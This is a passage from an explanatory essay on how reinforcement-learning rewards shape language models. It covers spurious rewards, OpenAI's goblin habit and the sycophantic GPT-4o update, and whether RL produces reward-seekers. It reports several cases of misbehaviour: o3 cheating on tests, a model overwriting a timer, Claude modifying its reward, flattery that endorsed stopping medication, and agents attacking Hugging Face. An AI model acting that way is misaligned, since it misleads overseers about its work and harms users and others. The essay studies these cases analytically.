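| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
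| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | – | −21.6 |

Of these five models, code helped only the two that were already more accurate with it. It also helped a sixth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which never wrote code on its own but whose accuracy rose from 3% to 13% when it was forced to. In another experiment, the researchers changed the format reward so that answers containing Python earned nothing, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved. When they made the same change to the incorrect reward, the model gained as much on MATH-500 as before and still improved on harder tests, though by less. Spurious rewards must therefore strengthen other useful habits too, and Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as one.

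### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, so random rewards don't improve a model just because most of the answers they reward are right. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are right and random rewards go to 8 of the 16. On average, 6 of the rewarded answers are right, but so are 6 of the other 8. Rewarded answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, so the pushes towards and away from right answers cancel.

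If the reward is independent of the answer, the average advantage is zero for every answer, and so is the average gradient. A single batch still moves the weights, because some answers happen to get higher rewards than others. The weights therefore take a random walk, and repeated runs should drift in different directions instead of all improving.

### How clipping could favour likely tokens

This calculation leaves out GRPO's clipping. GRPO samples a batch of answers and then updates the model several times on that batch, eight times in Shao and colleagues' setup. As in the previous section, ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the batch. With a clip of 0.2, each token contributes

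$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 0.8,\ 1.2)\,\hat A\big)$$

to the objective, where the clip function replaces any value below 0.8 with 0.8 and any value above 1.2 with 1.2. Once ρ exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token up, because a larger ρ would not raise the objective. A negative advantage still pushes it down. With random rewards the two would have cancelled, so removing one leaves an average push downwards. Below 0.8 the opposite happens, and the average push is upwards.

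These limits are proportional to the token's original probability. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down if its probability rises above 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it is never pushed down, but it is pushed up if it falls below 0.68. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping makes a model concentrate on whatever it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes Python. They found that the average probability of the sampled tokens rose during training with clipping and stayed about constant without it.

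The example exaggerates the asymmetry because it ignores the alternatives to the likely token. If that token rises from 0.85 to above 0.88, the alternatives together fall from 0.15 to below 0.12. At least one of them has then lost more than a fifth of its probability, so it gets an upward push, which takes probability from the other tokens and indirectly limits the likely token's rise. A smaller bias against unlikely tokens could remain, because fluctuations by equal factors up and down reach the upper limit first. Dividing a probability by 1.2 leaves 83% of it, which is still above the lower limit of 80%.

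### Switching clipping off

Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by removing clipping in three ways. One version deleted it from the code. The other two changed the batch sizes so that the model was updated only once per batch, which keeps ρ at 1. In the main comparison, none of these runs reproduced the increase in code use and accuracy over 650 steps.

Further runs were less conclusive. Without clipping, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. The runs with changed batch sizes were stable, but they had only an eighth as many updates, so the models may simply have learned less.

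Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model, training questions, learning rate and clip, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping was active on only about 0.1% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction was too small to provide a useful signal.

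The calculation alone doesn't show whether clipping caused the gains, because the larger part of each update is random and mostly cancels over time. A push 17 times smaller that always has the same direction would catch up after about 300 updates, since the sum of random pushes grows only as the square root of their number. But the runs are strong evidence against clipping as the main cause, because models trained without it still often improved.

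Chen and colleagues found that clipping consistently lowered the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, while training without clipping raised it. Accuracy could improve in either case. The evidence that clipping concentrates the model on likely text is therefore stronger than the evidence that this improves its answers. The February 2026 revision of Shao and colleagues' paper nonetheless presents clipping as the explanation for the gains from random rewards, although the original version left the exact mechanism to future work.

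### Test questions the model had already seen

Another explanation is contamination: the test questions were in the pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly 54.6% of the time, and Llama3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, neither model could complete any of the questions. Qwen had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 questions, probably with their solutions.

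To remove this advantage, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that need five or ten steps to evaluate. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on them. Random rewards gave unstable training and at most small gains, which faded when the number of steps rose from five to ten. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

Shao and colleagues' own results on competition questions show a similar weakness. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' pretraining data ended, correct rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

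These experiments make it very doubtful that random rewards improve mathematical ability in general. They don't show that the MATH-500 gains came from recitation, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers, which a model that only recited answers couldn't do. However, the model stopped using code when they rewrote the problems with a different story. It may have learned both the answers to some questions and a method that it applies to questions that look familiar.

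*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorisation inside Qwen and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before RL and right afterwards, so it partly assumes what it sets out to explain.

Contamination and clipping are also compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues use the clipping argument to explain how random rewards could bring out remembered answers. They suggest that a remembered answer consists mostly of high-probability tokens, like the 0.85 in the example, whereas the typical probability in their ten-step problems was about 0.5. They disagree with Shao and colleagues mainly about what the training amplifies.

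### Gains without any training

Some of the improvement doesn't require RL. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when they wrapped each question in its official chat template, the fixed text that marks a user's message and the model's reply. Much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiments, reports that adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if RL improves reasoning, it should at least beat what prompting achieves without training. By that standard, most of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards makes up for a poorly chosen starting prompt.

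This sensitivity also makes the clipping experiments harder to compare. Chen and colleagues used the default prompt of their training software, so their model may have behaved differently from Shao and colleagues' model at the start of training, even though the two had the same weights.

### Stronger starting models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help a model only if it is strong relative to the difficulty of the questions. They trained a Llama model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when its gradients became enormous. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. When they trained models on difficult AIME problems, the Llama model and the 32-billion-weight QwQ-32B improved, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's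 accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

They explain this by calculating how much of the push towards right answers a random reward destroys. If *n* of 16 answers are right, the average loss is

$$\frac{n\,(16-n)}{16}$$

which is 4 when 8 answers are right and 3 when 12 are. The loss is smaller for the stronger model, so they argue that it is more likely to improve. But the push that correct rewards would have provided is given by the same formula. A random reward therefore destroys all of it on average, for strong and weak models alike. The calculation helps to explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why their accuracy rises.

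The experiments are also weaker evidence against contamination than they seem. QwQ-32B comes from the Qwen team, so the Llama model is the only one from another family that improved. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the model the Llama model was built from and the model that taught it show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model is better evidence, because it may also be contaminated but didn't make similar gains. However, Shao and colleagues found that it did improve with random rewards, only more slowly.

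*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an October review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, presents clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations for the gains and concludes that the cause is unresolved. The studies used different prompts, clipping and models, so their results don't rule one another out. The cause does seem unresolved, but there is much stronger evidence that the gains are specific to certain models and tests.

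### The same reward from different starting points

Gupta and Joshi also describe a simple theory that predicts the effect of a faulty reward from its error rates:

$$J = 1 - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong answer}) - P(\text{no reward} \mid \text{right answer})$$

A perfect reward has a *J* of 1, and a reward assigned by coin toss has a *J* of 0. The model should learn when *J* is positive, though more slowly as *J* gets smaller, and should drift in no consistent direction when *J* is zero.

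In one of the studies reviewed, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for some questions during training with PPO. With 40% of the questions flipped, *J* was 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. With half of them flipped, it learned nothing, as the theory predicted. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although *J* was 0.4, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment, where *J* was zero. The theory leaves out what the model had already learned, so it cannot predict these differences.

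Someone who had measured the starting models could have made better predictions. For example, in the table of code use, OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers and was right less often when it did, which suggests that discouraging Python would help it. The model got worse when trained with the format reward or the incorrect reward alone, but it improved by 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively when Shao and colleagues withheld those rewards from answers that contained Python.

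Researchers can easily miss this dependence on the starting model when nearly all of them start with models from the same family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new RL methods on several model families and running a random reward as a control. If a random reward raises the score as much as the new method does, the gain can't be credited to the new method's reward.

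## A reward for playful style and the spread of goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its researchers found out why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. Shao and colleagues had chosen a reward and then observed its effect on their models, but in 2026 OpenAI started with a habit that nobody at the company could explain and traced it to one reward.

### Two thirds of the goblins

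OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, after users complained that its new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which the company did not find especially alarming.

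A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the words became more common again, and this time goblin mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. That personality, "Nerdy", added a system prompt that told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

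Something other than training could cause such a difference. A prompt that asks for playful language will make an unchanged model use more whimsical words, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more than others do. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions.

### What the audit measured

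OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs that a model had written during RL and that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

An output with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have responded to those. For the spread of the word this makes little difference, because a policy gradient reinforces every token of a well-scored answer. In the one-weight model from the first section, let *p* be the probability of including the word instead of the probability of saying "yes". With a step size of η, the average update is

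$$\text{change in } w = \eta\;p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the last factor is the average reward of outputs with the word minus that of outputs without it. The audit looked at exactly this difference. A correlation is often poor evidence of a cause, but here the update rule acts on the correlation itself.

The formula also implies that a rare habit grows slowly at first. For the same difference in reward, the push is about nine times as strong when the word appears in 10% of outputs as when it appears in 1%. If the word never appears, there is no push. So the model must have mentioned goblins occasionally before it was rewarded for doing so. OpenAI doesn't explain where those first mentions came from, though it says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

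The figure of 76.2% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts the datasets with a positive difference, not how large the difference was. Small positive differences in three quarters of the datasets and large negative ones in the rest would lower the word's frequency. Other rewards could also have discouraged the word. Neither seems likely, since mentions of goblins became more common under the Nerdy prompt.

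### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

A third of the goblin mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only with that prompt. The researchers therefore tracked the words during training in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose together in both, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other conversations.

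A simple mechanism could produce this pattern. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. If training adds 1.1 to the score of "goblin" regardless of the prompt, the probability of "goblin" roughly triples wherever it was small. It might go from 1% to almost 3% after one prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.03% after another.

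But two rates can also rise together because of a common cause. OpenAI trains its models with many rewards, and one used in ordinary conversations might have given creature words slightly higher scores. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward stood out. Still, a reward with a weak preference for creature words could matter as much as one with a strong preference if it applied to most conversations and the other to few.

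RL can have effects beyond the prompts used in training. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RL on chat prompts, with a reward model scoring the answers, improved maths results nearly as much as RL on maths problems. But a general skill may transfer to other prompts more easily than a verbal habit.

### From rewarded outputs to fine-tuning data

OpenAI also proposes a second route, through the data for supervised fine-tuning. RL rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs happen to contain goblins, so the model writes about goblins more often. Some of its outputs then become examples for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model mentions goblins more readily, so more of the outputs rewarded in the next round of RL contain them.

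If a model mentions goblins in 2% of its outputs and then trains on a random sample of those outputs, the rate should stay near 2%. But developers usually keep the better outputs. If an output with a goblin is twice as likely to be kept, goblins appear in 3.9% of the fine-tuning examples. If the model matches that rate and the process repeats, the share reaches 7.5% in the second round and 14% in the third.

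Fine-tuning could also spread the habit beyond Nerdy conversations. If developers fine-tuned the model on outputs from those conversations but left out the system prompt, it would learn to mention goblins in reply to ordinary messages. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data of its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were justified. So the habit had reached the fine-tuning data, as the proposed loop requires. We can't tell how much these examples contributed to the habit without knowing how many there were or how a model trained without them would have behaved.

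OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. This removed a prompt but did not change the model's weights. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality.

OpenAI employees noticed the problem when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes in full, bans mentioning goblins and several other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The public found the instruction before OpenAI had explained it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* includes a post from 28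 April in which the business professor Ethan Mollick guessed that the model would mention goblins a lot without the instruction. OpenAI published its account the next day.

### An experiment to separate the two routes

To fix this in training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. Because it made both changes together, the goblins' disappearance wouldn't show which route mattered more.

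A controlled experiment would start several RL runs from the same weights, with the same prompts and the same other rewards. Half the runs would use the original Nerdy reward. The other half would use a version adjusted so that outputs with and without creature words scored equally on average. No outputs would go back into fine-tuning. If goblins became more common in responses without the Nerdy prompt, but only in the runs with the original reward, that would establish direct transfer. To measure the second route, researchers could then fine-tune one copy of a model on all the outputs and another on only those that don't mention creatures. OpenAI has not reported such an experiment.

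Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, came closest, although they used supervised fine-tuning on small open models. They trained each model on answers that mentioned goblins, always under the same system prompt, and then tested it under other prompts. When the training prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with goblins appearing 61.9 percentage points more often under it than under the others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

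Earlier training made a large difference. The table gives averages over three specific training prompts:

| Goblin training | Mentions under the specific prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First with no system prompt, then under the specific one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first stage had already raised the rate of goblins under other prompts to 46.4%, so the second stage added only about 22 points of the final 68.0%. But that is still a large increase, since the same training on a fresh model led to almost no goblins under other prompts.

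These results make direct transfer from the Nerdy prompt less certain. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also suggests that a prompt which calls for a trait can confine it to that prompt, though its experiments don't cover RL. But a model that already mentions goblins in ordinary conversation seems much more likely to carry what it learns under a special prompt into other contexts. OpenAI's two routes may therefore have worked together, with creature words in the general fine-tuning data making the effects of each later round of Nerdy training spread further.

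### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had blamed its rewards for a more serious problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) cites a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

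OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. The company combines several weighted reward signals in RL, and the GPT‑4o update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

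Suppose a user shows the model a bad business plan, and the model samples one frank answer and one flattering answer. Two new signals, A and B, both give the flattering answer a higher score. Each takes a weight of 0.2 away from the main reward:

| Answer | Main reward | Signal A | Signal B | Total with A only | Total with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
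| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training with either signal alone still makes the frank answer more likely, but training with both makes the flattering answer more likely. Two changes can therefore each pass a test when tried separately but fail when combined. The real interaction may have been less simple, since not all of OpenAI's changes were reward signals.

The direction of the failure was predictable, since people are likely to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* had warned in 2016 that RL can go wrong in surprising ways when developers misspecify the reward. The company's guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

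None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The new model generally did well on the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But trials with users count thumbs-up ratings and preferences, which are close to what the new reward signal measured. If ratings favour flattery, a model trained on them will also do well in such a trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone, but OpenAI released it.

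The evidence for the cause is weaker than in the goblin case. Going back to the old version confirmed that something in the update was responsible, but the update had changed many things at once. OpenAI had tested the changes separately before combining them, so it could have removed them one at a time from the combined version, but it hasn't published such a comparison. Its explanation rests mostly on knowing what had changed and what ratings tend to reward. OpenAI says only that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

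In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Since the update changed both length and tone, these results don't show whether reducing flattery caused the additional errors.

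### Why OpenAI found the causes so late

OpenAI had every part of its training algorithm but could not understand all of it just by reading it. A programmer can read an update rule, or a reward that checks whether a number is correct. But no short program can judge whether an answer is playful, so the Nerdy reward presumably came from another language model with a great many weights of its own. Someone had to measure that model's scores to find that it scored goblins higher. Likewise, the effect of the thumbs-up signal depended on the habits of the people clicking.

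OpenAI could have run its audit before training, since the audit needs only outputs and their scores. Knowing what to look for is harder. A check of 50,000 words with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 500 harmless ones, and it would miss habits such as flattery that don't depend on particular words. But a list of the words with the largest differences in reward would be short enough to read, and "goblin" might well have been on it. Catching sycophancy required less foresight, because OpenAI already knew about the risk and only had to test for it after adding the new signal.

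It would have been harder to predict that goblins would spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. Zhao and colleagues propose a measurement that developers could make before fine-tuning, which compares a model's average internal activations under a given prompt with its average under no system prompt. Across four behaviours, habits trained under a prompt tended to spread less when the two averages were further apart (average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models tested).

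They also trained the model to answer web text under the Nerdy sentence as it would with no system prompt, which brought the sentence closer to the default. Sycophancy trained in afterwards spread much more widely, and the gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. For goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. A developer could use this measurement to rank prompts by risk, but it would have been a poor guide to how widely the goblins would spread.

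## Whether models trained on reward pursue reward

OpenAI's models mentioned goblins because a reward had favoured answers with goblins in them. This explains where the habit came from, but it doesn't mean that the models were trying to earn a high score. Many people expect RL to produce models with that aim. Textbooks describe RL as learning to maximise a numerical reward, so it seems natural that a capable model trained with RL would want reward, and might even take over the machinery that provides it.

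In 2022 Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued that training a model on reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded output. He thought that models trained this way mostly wouldn't come to care about reward itself.

### The robot and the button

Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy a room by pressing a button whenever it drops rubbish into a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations the robot's network is using to recognise rubbish, grasp it and find the bin. Later the robot learns how its training works and realises that it could press the button itself. Turner questions why it would, since its training strengthened computations about rubbish and none about the button.

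He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and finishing the task. For example, a cleaning robot would qualify if it reliably pressed its reward button and left the floor dirty. His argument covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which were used to train most of the language models in the earlier sections.

Some theorems guarantee that RL finds the behaviour with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent tries every action often enough. Turner points out that if such a guarantee applied to people, everyone would become a drug addict, even if the drug were on the other side of the world. Real learners don't try every action, and a robot that never presses a reward button gets no update for pressing it.

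Turner uses a comparison with evolution to argue that a process can select for something without producing minds that want it. Scott Alexander made the same comparison about next-token prediction. The point answers another common argument, that training must produce models that want reward because it selects for high reward. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If the robot earns reward only by filling the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for putting things into red objects.

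These replies refute the claim that RL produces reward-seekers by definition. They give weaker support to the forecast that it won't produce them, because something that need not happen may still be likely. That forecast also assumes that thoughts about reward play no part in the agent's choices when training begins. Turner noted at the time that he hadn't analysed how pretraining a language model might change this, and that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen reward-related thinking, since it would be useful in all of them.

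### Two policies with the same reward

The policy-gradient update shows why reward can't settle what a model is aiming at. For a task with a single decision, the average reward in training is

$$J=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

where *d*(*s*) is how often training presents situation *s*, π is the probability that the model takes action *a* there, and *r* is the reward. Nothing in the formula refers to the model's reasons. If two models give every action the same probability in every training situation, they earn the same average reward.

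For example, suppose a game character can go left or right and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Let *x*₁ be +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and let *x*₂ be the same for the end of the level. The character goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*ux*₁ + *vx*₂)). In training, the coin and the end are always both to the right. A model with *u* = 2 and *v* = 0 follows the coin and one with *u* = 0 and *v* = 2 heads for the end, but both go right 88% of the time in training.

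Suppose each model goes right, with an advantage of 1 and a step size of 1. Both weights rise by 0.12 in both models, so the coin-follower now has weights of (2.12, 0.12) and the other model has (0.12, 2.12). If the coin then appears on the left, the coin-follower goes right 12% of the time and the other model 88% of the time, just as before the update. Any number of further updates on the same kind of level would leave these probabilities unchanged. A level with the coin on the left would distinguish the models, because a reward for going left raises *u* and lowers *v*.

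Two larger networks that act alike receive the same reward but may receive different updates, because the gradient also depends on the weights that produced the action. With *u*² and *v*² in place of *u* and *v*, as in the rewritten classifier from the section on linear models, the larger of the two would grow faster, and in this sense reward strengthens what is already there.

The same reasoning applies if *x*₁ stands for "this answer does what the user wants" and *x*₂ for "this answer will score well". With a perfect grader, the two always agree, so training can't distinguish a model that follows *x*₁ from one that follows *x*₂. With an imperfect grader, some answers score well without doing what the user wants, and in those cases training rewards the model that follows *x*₂.

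### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a full-sized version of the coin experiment. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a network with PPO on many different computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall.

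Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network kept its abilities in the new levels but used them for something other than what its training had rewarded.

The network still picks up many coins, because they are often in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 100,000 training levels, in which the trained network got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A network that ignored the coin would have got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that even this difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained network being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

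The behaviour depends heavily on the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the network became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the network to find coins placed anywhere.

Changing the training objective can also reduce goal misgeneralisation. Ordinary RL maximises average reward, so rare kinds of level have little influence. If a network misses the coin half the time in 2% of levels, it loses only 1% of the possible reward. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the agent's largest regret in any level, where regret is the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got, so a bad result in a rare level counts in full. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves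 that training for average reward can produce goal misgeneralisation if the levels that separate the two goals are rare enough, and that ideal minimax-regret training can't. In experiments, existing versions of the method reduced the problem but didn't always prevent it.

PPO also trains a "critic", which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. The critic should track reward if any part of the system does, but its estimates rose near the end of the level and were about the same with or without a coin. When the researchers made the final wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic valued the spot just before the wall most highly. So the agent was pursuing neither the reward nor the critic's estimate of it.

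Langosco and colleagues expected networks to learn goals that are easier than the intended one, but this expectation doesn't always identify which goal a network will learn. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Someone who knew only the reward and the update rule would have had no reason to predict that the agent would follow colour rather than shape.

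The CoinRun result supports Turner's point that the reward in training doesn't determine what a model pursues. It is weak evidence about whether a language model would seek reward, because nothing in the game showed the agent the reward or described how its training worked, so the agent never had the option of seeking reward.

### Learners that use reward as information

Critics of Turner's argument reply that some systems do represent reward and choose actions to get more of it. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, is rewarded in training for winning, and it searches through possible moves for those most likely to lead to a win. It is model-based, meaning it predicts the results of its actions before choosing. Turner had limited his claim to model-free methods, which don't plan this way.

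Even a model-free method can train a network that learns to plan or to adapt. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and the left one usually gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the levers' rewards are then swapped, it keeps pulling the left one until further training changes its weights. Now suppose the network receives its past choices and rewards as input, and the rewards sometimes swap during training. After a new swap, it changes levers within a few unrewarded pulls, even though its weights stay fixed.

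We can calculate how many losses in a row the agent should tolerate before it switches levers. If the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, each loss is four times as likely with the bad lever. If the odds that the levers have recently swapped start at 1 to 100, they are 64 to 100 after three losses in a row and 256 to 100 after four, so the agent should switch after the fourth. A network that behaves like this uses reward as evidence about where to find more reward. Policy-gradient training produced such a network, even though the training method has no model of the levers.

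This example refutes any claim that policy-gradient methods can't produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that language models are reward-seekers, as some of Turner's critics maintain. The lever-puller can see its rewards and can do well only by using them. A language model usually answers without seeing its reward and can often do well just by working on the problem.

Others take the middle position that models such as OpenAI's o3 aim to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what the user had in mind. If the task is to make some tests pass, tampering with the tests counts as solving it. On this view, o3 wouldn't overwrite its own reward, but it would look for ways to succeed that its training never rewarded.

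### Cheating and valuing reward

Cheating by language models had become common by 2025. METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* reports that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on the RE-Bench tasks and in 8 of 1,087 runs on the HCAST tasks. Many readers took such findings as proof that Turner was wrong.

He replied in December 2025 that the term "reward hacking" covers two different things. One is finding an unintended way to satisfy the grader, such as writing the expected answers to the tests into a program. The other is valuing the reward signal for its own sake. He had made a similar point before, when he posted as TurnTrout that a model may be optimising for something like passing the tests. The table shows how three simplified motives would differ:

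| The model wants to | With an accurate grader | When the tests can be fooled | When it can overwrite the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| do what the user intended | does the task | does the task | leaves it alone |
| pass the tests | does the task | cheats | leaves it alone |
| get a high reward | does the task | cheats | overwrites it |

METR's figures belong in the third column, where the last two motives look the same. For the fourth column, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. He thinks his argument predicted this result.

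The figure is evidence against that model strongly pursuing reward. But a model could pursue a high score without tampering with the reward function, because it predicts that tampering would be detected or because earlier training discouraged it. Turner also acknowledges that researchers had no data on forms of reward-seeking that don't involve tampering.

The two kinds of reward hacking can be hard to tell apart. In one case a critic raised, a model told to make a function run quickly overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. This is tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but closer to fooling a test if the reward function only reads the timer.

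A model's written reasoning may not settle whether it pursues reward either. Turner notes that a model which writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI. Investigators face the same difficulty outside the laboratory. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) inferred from records of the agents' behaviour that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly interested in how their scorer worked.

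Turner has withdrawn his 2022 argument that an agent's main aims form early in RL, before it knows anything about reward, much as people come to love their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and RL before its own RL begins, so RL can strengthen thoughts about reward from the first step. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, both for this reason and because models are trained on many stories in which clever AIs want reward, and may come to imitate them.

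He still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce a reward optimiser by itself, and he has said what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible example of a model that

- chooses more reward without completing the task over completing it without the reward, more than 70% of the time and in a variety of tasks;
- acquired this preference from standard RL, without instructions or examples telling it to maximise reward; and
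- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

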